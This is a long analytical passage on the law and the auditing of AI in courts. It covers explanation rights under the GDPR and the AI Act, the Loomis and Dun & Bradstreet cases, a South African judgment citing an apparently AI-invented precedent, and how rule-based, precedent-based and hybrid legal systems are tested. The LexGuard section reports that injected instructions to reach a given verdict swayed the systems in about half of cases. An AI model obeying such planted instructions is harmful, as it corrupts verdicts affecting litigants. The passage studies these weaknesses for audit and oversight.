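If a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The person can request this information from the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use their data, which normally has a month to answer. The controller must also give people this information without a request, when it obtains their data or soon after.

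The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this did not explain her score. Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough.

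CK sued again, and the Vienna court found clear signs that the information was false. The company had told her that her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check these disclosures, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

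The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. She had to be able to understand which of her data the software had used, however complex its operations were. For credit scoring, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

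A made-up lender shows what such an explanation would contain. Suppose its program starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 20 for each year at the current address, deducts 60 for each missed payment and rejects anyone below 550. An applicant with four years at her address and one missed payment scores

500 + (4 × 20) − (1 × 60) = 520

The lender tells the applicant that without the missed payment she would have scored 580 points and been accepted. If she never missed a payment, she knows what to contest. But she does not learn why a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points, or whether missed payments predict anything.

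A tester can produce the same kind of statement for a language model by altering the file, but the statement has to be true. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds right, and the court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had arrived at the real assessment. This is a duty to report the causes of a decision rather than a justification for it, though only at the level of data and criteria.

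Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. The court held that a controller who claims this must give the allegedly secret information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

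### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest general duties on systems it classes as high-risk, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 8 covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar systems for alternative dispute resolution. Point 8 would cover a program that drafted Brooks's conviction, but not one that removes names from published judgments, because the Act's recitals exclude purely ancillary administrative work. It is less clear whether document-assembly tools like Frankfurt's FRIDA count as high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people.

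Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organization that uses it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its technical capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. A court that uses the system would receive these instructions, but the article gives litigants no right to see them.

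Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A judge who has two minutes to review each draft has little real oversight, even if the software lets the judge reject drafts.

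Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives litigants a right to an explanation. A person who is significantly affected by a decision, and who considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a human made the decision based on the system's output. It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right.

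The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. It moved the duties for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027. Whether Article 86 is also delayed is less clear. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 delayed the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14, but Article 86 is in a later chapter. Read literally, that would leave Article 86 in force since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the chapter that the Commission proposed to delay. Anyone who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 will probably face the argument that no tool yet counts as high-risk.

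The Omnibus on AI did not amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed to reword that article in a separate bill, also in November 2025. The proposed wording would allow an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the Council must approve that bill separately, so an auditor should check which text was in force on the date of the decision.

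### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

The United States has no general federal counterpart to these rights, and defendants there have relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process. *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016, is the best-known example. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

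Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, because the developer treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that the score described groups of offenders rather than him, and that the program took account of his sex.

The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record the program used. It found the sentence individualized enough because the score was only one of several considerations, and the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing.

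But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. The report must also warn in writing that, among other things, the developer keeps the weighting secret, the scores rest on group data, and some studies suggest the program may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

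The reasoning on accuracy is the weakest part of the judgment. In the lender example, an applicant could confirm her address history and her missed payment and still not know whether 60 points was a sensible deduction. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The judge's assurance that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score is also hard to test.

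### Self-revising algorithms in France

In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection bill. The bill allowed public authorities to make more kinds of individual decisions solely by algorithm. Senators objected that some algorithms can revise the rules they apply, so an authority would no longer know the basis of its own decisions and would in effect give up its power to make rules.

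The Council upheld the provision because the bill included safeguards. The authority must state in each decision that an algorithm produced it, and must explain the algorithm's main characteristics to anyone affected who asks. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis of a decision. A person who appeals within the administration is entitled to a new decision that is not based on the algorithm alone. A court can then review the decision and require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The bill also barred solely automated decisions based on sensitive data.

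The Council then held that an authority must control the processing, and changes to it, well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled her case. It therefore concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on a learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

The Council's last sentence does not ban every machine-learning system. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training does not revise anything while it decides cases, so the ban does not cover it. The model may still fail the preceding requirement of a detailed explanation, since an authority does not meet that requirement if it can say only that the model gave one word a higher probability than another. A model that a supplier updates remotely is a doubtful case, because people make the changes but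 the authority may not have approved them. The French rule on trade secrets is stricter than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because under French law secrecy can stop an authority from using the algorithm as the sole basis of its decisions.

### A South African judgment with an invented precedent

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, began as a dispute over school fees. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) ruled that they should stay. In a second judgment, he refused the father permission to appeal and ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father pursued his case in a higher court.

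The father appealed against that order. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers submitted a list of errors in the second judgment. Both sides agreed on 11 discrepancies, and the table that Justice Ingrid Opperman later included in her opinion has 12 entries. Some were wrong reference numbers, a mistake people have always made. In other entries, the acting judge had attributed words from one case to another. The judgment relied several times on a precedent that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA".

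All three judges dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July 2026, but two expressly declined to discuss AI. The third, Opperman, wrote separately. She called AI "the most plausible explanation", at least for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. She thought it improper to ask him privately and wanted him to answer to the profession's disciplinary body.

Opperman's reasoning about AI is therefore conditional. Section 34 of the South African Constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. She wrote that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view, and that law must be verifiable, so that others can find and check a source. If she had been able to conclude that the reasoning was AI-generated and "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found that the father's section 34 rights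 had been infringed. Instead, she decided the question again from real authorities, reached the same result as the acting judge, and said she would send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council for investigation.

She could hardly have gone further because, as Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* explains, South African courts keep judicial deliberation confidential, and no procedure exists for disclosing how a judge drafted a judgment. The errors came to light only because one side's lawyers checked the citations. There was better evidence in an earlier South African dispute, which a lawyer recalls in a column for ITWeb. The losing party learned from the arbitrator's itemized bill that his assistant had written the first draft of the award. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award and said that the question was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. The column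 also mentions a report that a Quebec court set aside an arbitrator's award in which invented precedents suggested that he had delegated the decision to AI.

India's Supreme Court took a stricter position in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, which Opperman quotes. It held on 2 July 2026 that a decision resting on AI-invented precedents is no decision at all, whether or not the invented material affected the outcome. This rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what persuaded the judge. But it may undo a correct result because of one invented citation, and it does not cover a judge who signs a machine-written judgment whose citations are all real.

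### Rules for judges

England and Wales regulate judges' use of AI through guidance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2025) stresses that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The first version, from December 2023, also said that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a litigant may never learn that a judge used AI.

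The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) followed in October 2026. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, attributes it to Sir Colin Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls, one of the country's most senior judges. Birss had previously used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. Legal Cheek quotes the statement that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. A central steering group oversees the development, testing and introduction of tools, and receives reports of problems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) notes that the judiciary is piloting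 AI for tasks ranging from summarizing documents to transcription.

Italy put a similar rule into a statute. Article 15 of Law 132/2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, the Ministry of Justice must authorize the testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts. Article 14, which covers public administration, requires that people be able to find out how the AI works and trace how officials used it. Article 15 gives litigants no such right.

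UNESCO's December 2025 *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* are not binding. They list fifteen principles, including explainability, auditability and human oversight, and are mainly useful to courts that have no rules of their own on AI. The High Court in Johannesburg has none, so it invites new acting judges to consider UNESCO's and the United Kingdom's guidance.

Rules like these depend on distinguishing helping from deciding, which is hard to do with drafts. According to an opinion article in Deccan Herald, the Gujarat High Court in India bans AI from drafting orders but permits "support in drafting". Someone reading only the finished judgment could not tell whether AI had drafted it or only supported the drafting.

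### Duties and evidence

The table lists evidence that would go a long way towards showing compliance. A court might ask for more in a particular case.

| Duty | Who owes it, to whom and when | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as read in *SCHUFA* | The controller, to the affected person, for any significant decision based solely on automated processing | The exception that permits the decision; records of how often people depart from the output, and why |
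| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), as read in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The controller, to the person on request, with alleged secrets going to an authority or court | A plain account of the data and criteria used, with test runs that confirm which changes would alter the result |
| AI Act Article 13 | The provider, to the deployer, from December 2027 | Instructions that state the tool's accuracy and limits for this kind of case |
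| AI Act Article 14 | The provider, through the tool's design, for the benefit of those who oversee it, from December 2027 | Trials in which judges notice and reject faulty drafts in the time they normally have |
| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer, to the affected person on request; starting date open to argument | A statement of what the software did and the main elements of the decision, consistent with the system's logs |
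| *Loomis* | The sentencing court, to the defendant, when it considers a COMPAS score | The written warnings, and reasons that support the sentence without the score |
| French decision 2018-765 DC | The public authority, to the affected person and, if asked, a court | A notice on the decision, a detailed explanation of the individual case, and a record of who approved each change to the rules |
| Section 34 in Opperman's opinion in *FJL v TGO* | The judge, to the parties, in every judgment | Authorities that exist and support the text; notes that show the judge's own reasoning |
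| The English position statement and Italy's Article 15 | The judge, in every case that involves AI | A saved copy of each AI output, with the judge's corrections and independent conclusions |

None of these duties expressly requires anyone to disclose the causes inside a model, such as which activations led it to write "guilty". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes close because it requires a true explanation, but the court accepted causes that a tester can establish from outside the model. The French duty to explain a case in detail could require more. An authority that could not meet that duty through outside testing would have to examine the model's internals, choose a simpler system, or stop using software as the sole basis of its decisions.

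## Choosing a system whose reasoning can be inspected

A court or agency can avoid some opacity by choosing software that outsiders can check. It can buy a program that applies encoded rules, a program that compares a case with precedents, or a language model, alone or with a separate program that checks the logic. Encoded rules leave the clearest record, but they cover the least law, and a person still has to answer the hardest questions. A language model will produce an answer to almost any legal question, but outsiders can check much less of how it reached that answer.

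### A statute as a program

In the early 1980s, a group of computer scientists turned much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a program, which they describe in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). They used Prolog, a language in which a program consists of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act became the rule that a person acquires citizenship on a certain date if she was born in the United Kingdom on that date, the Act was in force, and one of her parents was then a citizen or settled in the country. Other rules define terms such as "parent", which means a mother or a father.

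The program works backward to determine whether Peter is a citizen. It searches for a rule that would make him one, then for other rules that would establish each of that rule's conditions. When it runs out of rules, it prompts the user for a fact, such as where Peter was born. It can then explain its answer with a trace of the rules it applied and the facts it used. The trace is faithful by construction, because the listed rules are the ones that produced the answer. Sergot and colleagues also kept the program close to the wording of the Act, so a lawyer can compare each rule with its section.

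That comparison matters because encoding a statute involves interpreting it. The team worked by trial and error and often had to revise early rules when they reached later sections. For example, the Act treats a man as the father of his legitimate children only, but children can become legitimate when their parents marry. Whether a man counts as a parent therefore depends on the date, and the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents. They also made at least one choice that departs from the Act. If someone finds an abandoned newborn in the United Kingdom, the Act treats the baby as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". This implies citizenship from birth, but the program starts it on the day of discovery because nobody is likely to know the exact date of birth. An auditor needs a list of such choices because the trace doesn't identify them.

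The Act also contains vague terms such as "good character", which the program does not define. It can assume the condition holds and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a review by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, warns that a user who confirms such a term may not understand it as the courts do. The review also notes that the program includes no case law. The program's designers never intended it for real decisions.

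### Encoding the 47 grams

The presumption against Steven Brooks works like the rule on abandoned babies. Ho (2025), in *Revisiting the Constitutionality of Presumptions in the Misuse of Drugs Act 1973*, a study of Singapore's drug laws, sets out the general form. If the prosecution proves one fact, and there is not enough evidence against a second fact, the court must find the second fact. This is a default rule with an exception, and five rules are enough to encode a simple version of the Brooks case:

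```
1. x is guilty of possession with intent to distribute
      if x possessed the drug
      and the court must find intent

2. the court must find intent
      if other evidence proves intent beyond reasonable doubt

3. the court must find intent
      if the drug weighed more than 28 grams
      and not [x has rebutted the presumption]

4. x has rebutted the presumption
      if x's evidence of personal use is sufficient

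5. x is guilty of simple possession
      if x possessed the drug
      and not [the court must find intent]
```

Suppose a judge asks the program whether Brooks is guilty of possession with intent to distribute. It runs as follows:

1. Rule 1 requires possession, which Brooks concedes.
2. Rule 1 also requires a finding of intent. The program tries rule 2 and asks the judge whether other evidence proves intent. She answers no, because she thinks a heavy user might own the same paraphernalia.
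3. The program tries rule 3. Since 47 is more than 28, the presumption applies unless Brooks has rebutted it.
4. Rule 4 depends on whether his evidence is sufficient. No rule defines "sufficient", so the program asks the judge.
5. If she answers no, the presumption stands and rule 1 makes Brooks guilty. If she answers yes, rule 3 fails, and rule 5 makes him guilty of simple possession only.

The program has only compared two numbers and kept the questions in order. The verdict depends on the judge's answer at step 4. The trace records that answer but not her reasons, which she still has to write herself.

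A programmer might try to remove the gap with a rule of thumb, such as accepting evidence of personal use as sufficient if the drugs would last the defendant less than 14 days. Brooks estimated that he had enough for 12 to 16 days. Under this rule, he would be guilty of the more serious offence at 16 days but not at 12. The rule makes the program look more precise, but the result depends on a number that nobody can verify.

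Before the judge weighs the evidence, someone has to choose between the two readings of "rebuttable". Ho calls the stricter one a legal burden, which in Singapore means the defendant must disprove the presumed fact on the balance of probabilities. Under the lighter one, an evidential burden, the presumption no longer applies once the defendant has made the fact a live issue, and the prosecution must then prove it in the normal way. If the court thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the cocaine was for Brooks's own use, he has failed to rebut the presumption under a legal burden and is convicted under rule 3. Under an evidential burden, the presumption no longer applies and the 30 per cent chance leaves a reasonable doubt, so rule 2 is not satisfied either.

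The wording of a statute may not settle which encoding is right. A former version of Western Australia's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1981* deemed a person to have intent to sell or supply "unless the contrary is proved", and a Gibraltar ordinance in the Gibraltar Law Reports uses almost the same phrase. These words seem to impose a legal burden, and Singapore's courts read their own drug presumptions that way. But Hong Kong's highest court has read presumptions about a defendant's knowledge as imposing only an evidential burden, according to CLIC's *Mental element of possession*, a public guide to Hong Kong law. Thresholds also need careful encoding, since Singapore's presumption applies to more than 2 grams of diamorphine (">" in the program), whereas Gibraltar's applied to 20 grams or more of cannabis ("≥").

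The "not" in rule 3 creates another risk, because Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. This suits a presumption when the defendant offers no evidence, but the program will also convict Brooks if a clerk forgets to enter his evidence. Linna and Linna would require that a system can report that a fact is unproven and then apply the burden of proof openly. The program above should therefore not finish until somebody has answered the question at step 4.

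### Arguing from precedents

Courts often decide whether evidence is sufficient by looking at earlier cases, and a second family of programs works similarly. HYPO, which covers trade secret disputes, describes cases by dimensions. A dimension is a kind of fact that can favour one side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders who learned the secret. Its successor, CATO, uses simpler factors, which are either present or absent. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 factors, 13 for each side. The plaintiff's case is stronger, for example, if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4) or the plaintiff took security measures (F6). The defendant's case is stronger if the plaintiff told outsiders about the product (F10), if someone could work out the secret by taking the product apart (F16), or if the defendant did so (F25).

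In an invented dispute over a paint formula, the plaintiff has F4 and F6 in its favour and the defendant has F16. An argument in the style of HYPO then takes three steps:

1. The plaintiff cites a case that a plaintiff won with F4 alone, against F10 and F16.
2. The defendant replies with a case that a defendant won with F16 and F25, although the plaintiff had F6.
3. The plaintiff distinguishes the defendant's case. The defendant there had really reverse-engineered the secret and had signed no nondisclosure agreement.

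The plaintiff has the better argument because its own position is stronger than that of the plaintiff in the case it cited. It has every factor that helped the earlier plaintiff, and it faces no factor that the earlier plaintiff did not also face. If P stands for the plaintiff's factors and D for the defendant's, a case that a plaintiff won supports the new plaintiff most strongly when

P(old) ⊆ P(new) and D(new) ⊆ D(old)

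where ⊆ means that every factor in the first set is also in the second. Anyone can check this by hand. The losing side can argue that a factor is missing, that the program has wrongly marked one as present, or that it has overlooked a precedent. When no precedent meets the condition, the program can still set out the arguments for each side, but a judge has to choose between them.

The main drawback is the work of building the catalogue. Legal experts had to derive CATO's factors from written cases, and the factors cover only one type of claim. A similar catalogue for drug cases might include paraphernalia, bulk discounts and heavy personal use, and it would help a judge explain why Brooks's evidence was or wasn't sufficient. Somebody also has to read each new case and identify its factors. F6 requires "concrete" security measures, and lawyers may disagree about whether a locked drawer is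 enough. Researchers now have language models do this reading, which saves time but makes this first step harder to inspect. Zhang and Ashley have also looked for traces of the factors inside such models.

### Language models on their own

A language model needs no encoded statute or catalogue of factors. Given the Brooks file and the text of the law, it will produce a verdict on whether his evidence is sufficient and several paragraphs supporting it. An outsider can check whether the cited authorities exist and whether the argument is sound, but cannot find the rule that produced the verdict, as they could in a Prolog program. The same file can also produce different verdicts, as the ten runs of each invented case showed earlier. Models sometimes get even simple logic about duties wrong.

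Linna and Linna think current models work best where reference material is plentiful, the concepts are clearly defined, and someone can split the task into narrow steps. Applying the burden of proof is particularly difficult because it requires recognizing weak evidence, and language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. One remedy is to read the model's confidence from its logits and withhold any answer below a threshold. This works less well for long answers, and the score may reflect how often similar wording led to a conviction in the training data.

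Linna and Linna argue that the instructions given to the model should be open to discovery, like other evidence, because a small change in wording can alter the output. They compare the choice of model to an expert witness's choice of instrument. If a court keeps a record of both the instructions and the model used, a litigant can at least repeat the run.

### A language model joined to a solver

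Hybrid systems try to combine a language model's ability to read with a program's strict logic. The model translates the case into a formal version, and a solver works out what follows. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) runs a real Chinese drug case through its system, L4M. Gong Qiang, a repeat offender, sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug for 1,000 yuan. Two copies of a language model processed the case file, one instructed to argue for the prosecution and the other for the defence. The prosecution argument emphasised his earlier convictions and cited the article on repeat offending, while the defence argument emphasised the small quantity and cited the article on confessions. Another model then converted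 both arguments into fields that the solver could use, such as "reoffended within five years: true" and "action: trafficking narcotics".

The solver, a widely used program called Z3, tested the penalty rules for drug trafficking from the most severe to the least. It rejected the rules for large quantities and for 10 to 50 grams, then the rule for small quantities with serious circumstances, because the fields recorded no such circumstances. The remaining rule allowed up to three years in prison. L4M's final output was two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan, whereas the court had imposed one year and two months in prison and a fine of 11,000 yuan. Both prison terms fit the rule, so either would pass the solver's check.

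The solver's part of this is easy to audit. But before the solver began, the system had already decided the legal question of whether a repeat offender's sale involved "serious circumstances". The designers had reduced the term to a short list that included armed protection and international trafficking, and the model found nothing in the file that matched the list. L4M also gives every field a default value, so if a file does not mention the defendant's age, for example, the system treats him as an adult. Robodebt's income averaging was the same kind of assumption.

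In the Brooks case, a hybrid system could read the file, set the field "evidence of personal use is sufficient" to false, and pass that value to the five rules above. The solver would then produce a flawless trace ending in a conviction. The trace would look the same if a judge had considered the question and filled in the field. The process would still be opaque at the step where the language model translates the file into a value for the field.

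### How well hybrids perform

The same group's newer system, LexGuard, uses the same basic design with GPT-5.2 as its language model. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested it on Chinese criminal cases. They scored one task, naming the provisions that define the offence, by F1, a number out of 100 that is high only if a system finds most of the right provisions and few wrong ones. LexGuard scored 79.0 and GPT-5.2 alone scored 75.5. The gain came from naming fewer wrong provisions, though LexGuard also missed slightly more of the right ones. Its typical error in predicting prison terms was 12.7 months, compared with 14.5 for GPT-5.2.

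Chen and colleagues also removed parts of LexGuard to see what each contributed. Removing the solver lowered the score on the same task from 79.0 to 61.0. The plain model scored 69.9 in this experiment rather than 75.5, so the size of LexGuard's lead is uncertain. LexGuard was much better than the plain model at telling similar offences apart. When one or more of a group of easily confused provisions applied, it picked exactly the right ones in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for the plain model.

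LexGuard did much less well when the researchers added misleading material that should not have changed the result, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or an instruction to reach a certain verdict. These attacks succeeded against LexGuard 50 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the plain model. The weakness probably lies in the translation, since the solver cannot correct wrong facts that the model gives it. Chen and colleagues say that mistakes in identifying people or conditions can spread through the whole process. They also say that LexGuard covers only statutes, and they leave case law and open-textured terms to future work.

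L4M's results support the same conclusion. When the systems were told which provisions applied, L4M's predicted sentences were off by an average of 12.1 months, compared with 16.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet, a plain language model. When they had to find the provisions themselves, Claude was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 16.0 months against L4M's 17.3. Plain models are also improving quickly. GPT-5.2 alone identified offence provisions about as well as the full L4M system had with older models, although the samples were different. The main reason to choose a hybrid is therefore its trace, because its lead in accuracy may not last.

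LexGuard costs about 8 US cents and takes under two minutes per case. It is cheap partly because language models also translate the statutes into formal rules. The developers check that the rules are well formed and consistent with one another, and that known cases trigger the expected provisions. A rule could pass all these checks and still misstate an exception that no test case involved, so a lawyer should compare each rule with the statute, as with the Nationality Act program.

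### Matching the design to the decision

Linna and Linna describe the requirements a system must meet to do judicial reasoning and suggest turning each one into a test for a particular area of law. The table applies some of these requirements to the four designs, with LexGuard and L4M as examples of hybrids.

| Requirement | Encoded rules | Factors and precedents | Language model alone | Model with solver |
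|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the law in force at the time | Reliable if every rule carries its dates | Someone must remove outdated precedents | May cite repealed law; a dated collection of statutes helps | Reliable if the formal rules carry dates |
| Prefer a special law to a general one | A priority rule can do this | Outside its scope | May overlook the special law | LexGuard has priority rules |
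| Use precedents | Only if someone encodes them | Its main strength | Can try, but a lawyer must check | LexGuard does not cover case law |
| Apply open terms such as "reasonable" | Leaves them to the user | Compares the case with earlier ones | Gives an answer that nobody can trace to a rule | The translation may settle them unnoticed |
| Recognize that a fact is unproven | Only if the program separates "unknown" from "false" | Only if users can mark a factor as uncertain | Often overconfident | L4M fills gaps with default values |
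| Leave a record that a party can challenge | Rules applied and facts used | Factors and precedents compared | Instructions and output, but not the cause | Rules and extracted facts, but not why the model chose those facts |

Encoded rules suit decisions that depend on dates, amounts and thresholds, such as filing deadlines, benefit rates and simple debt claims. They treat identical inputs identically, which is an advantage only if the rules are right. Programmers must update them whenever the law changes. Modelling cases as factors is worth the effort in a narrow field with many decided cases, where lawyers already argue by comparing facts. A language model alone is safest when it assists someone who will form their own view. Linna and Linna suggest using it as a "sparring partner" that looks for weaknesses in an argument.

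Hybrid systems make most sense where the rules are clear but the documents are messy. Linna and Linna sketch one for small consumer claims, such as those under €10,000. The language model would extract dates, amounts and descriptions of the defect, with a source and a confidence score for each, and send contradictory or doubtful cases to a person. The system would then apply rules written by people to decide the claim, and staff could correct a fact and run the case again. Linna and Linna have not built or tested this design, and they call encoding the rules of a complex field "a monumental undertaking".

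Their design could also show the extracted facts to both parties before the solver runs. Most litigants can't read formal logic, but they can tell whether a date or an amount is wrong. Brooks's lawyer would see that the software had marked his evidence as insufficient, and could insist that the judge decide that question herself.

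## Testing the judgments from outside

An auditor who cannot see inside a system can still give it cases, change them and compare the verdicts. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of cases the system decides correctly. But a system can score highly without having learned the law, so the auditor also has to check whether its verdicts are consistent, whether they stay the same when a case is run again, how easily a good advocate can sway them, and whether they depend on legally irrelevant wording.

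### High scores with two conditions missing

In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Claimants had to meet six conditions. They had to be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid four of their last five contributions, be married to the patient, not be absent from the UK, and have no more than £3,000 in capital. The hospital also had to be within a certain distance if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

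A program generated 2,400 cases to train three small neural networks. Half the claimants met every condition. The program split the rest into six equal groups, made each group fail a different condition, and set their other details at random. Each case also contained 52 irrelevant facts. On 2,000 new cases of the same kind, the networks were right 98.75 to 99.25 per cent of the time.

Bench-Capon then tested one condition at a time. For age, he took claimants who met all the other conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks accepted almost everyone, including children. The third, which was the least accurate, took some account of age and sex but still accepted people who were far too young. All three ignored the distance condition.

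They could do this because a claimant who failed one condition usually failed others too. Suppose a network knows four conditions and assumes that everyone meets the other two. Of 1,200 ineligible claimants, it rejects the 800 whom the program made fail one of the four. The remaining 400 have roughly an even chance of failing each known condition by accident, so the number it wrongly accepts is

400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25

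That is 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 99 per cent. When Bench-Capon tested the networks on ineligible claimants who each failed only one condition, accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. Training on such claimants raised it to about 98 per cent for two of the networks, and the age test also improved, although women now qualified at 45 and men at 50. The retrained networks scored almost the same as before on the original test, so an auditor with only that test could not have told which version had learned more of the law.

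Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and 50 runs of each set-up. Their simplest network scored 99.0 per cent on ordinary cases and 50.1 per cent on cases that depended on distance, the score it would have got by approving everyone. With about twenty times as much training data, it scored 99.8 per cent on ordinary cases but only 64.4 per cent on distance. The distance score rose to 97.2 per cent when the training set was the same size but each ineligible claimant in it failed only one condition.

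They found a similar gap with real law. Under Dutch tort law, a person must pay for damage only if, among other things, the act is imputable to them, for example because they were at fault. Networks trained on 500 cases classified about 98 per cent of ordinary test cases correctly. But when imputability was the only condition missing, the deepest network wrongly classified the person as liable in 87.5 per cent of cases.

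Steging and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy first and then writing a separate test set for each legal condition, much as programmers test each part of a program on its own. But as Bench-Capon had already noticed, only someone who knows the conditions can tell that one is missing. The answers in the test also have to be right. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked an earlier dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The dataset labelled 3,549 training cases as having no violation, but the court had reached that conclusion in only 652 of them. The court had declared most of the others inadmissible without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated.

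### Answers that contradict each other

An auditor can test language models in the same way by writing questions with known answers. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) used a program to generate puzzles in which one should believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice reports that a train is late and Bob calls her a liar, one should not believe her. If Charlie then calls Bob a liar, one should believe Alice again. In a chain like this, one should believe the first witness whenever the number of witnesses is odd. The program drew on 474 names and 90 statements, so a model could not simply have memorized the answers.

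The seven models often failed even short puzzles, though all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models. On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o-mini was right 54 per cent of the time, but it would have scored 52 per cent by always answering "yes". In puzzles where several witnesses could attack the first one, a model could have scored about 91 per cent by always answering "no". An auditor should therefore compare every score with what a single fixed answer would achieve.

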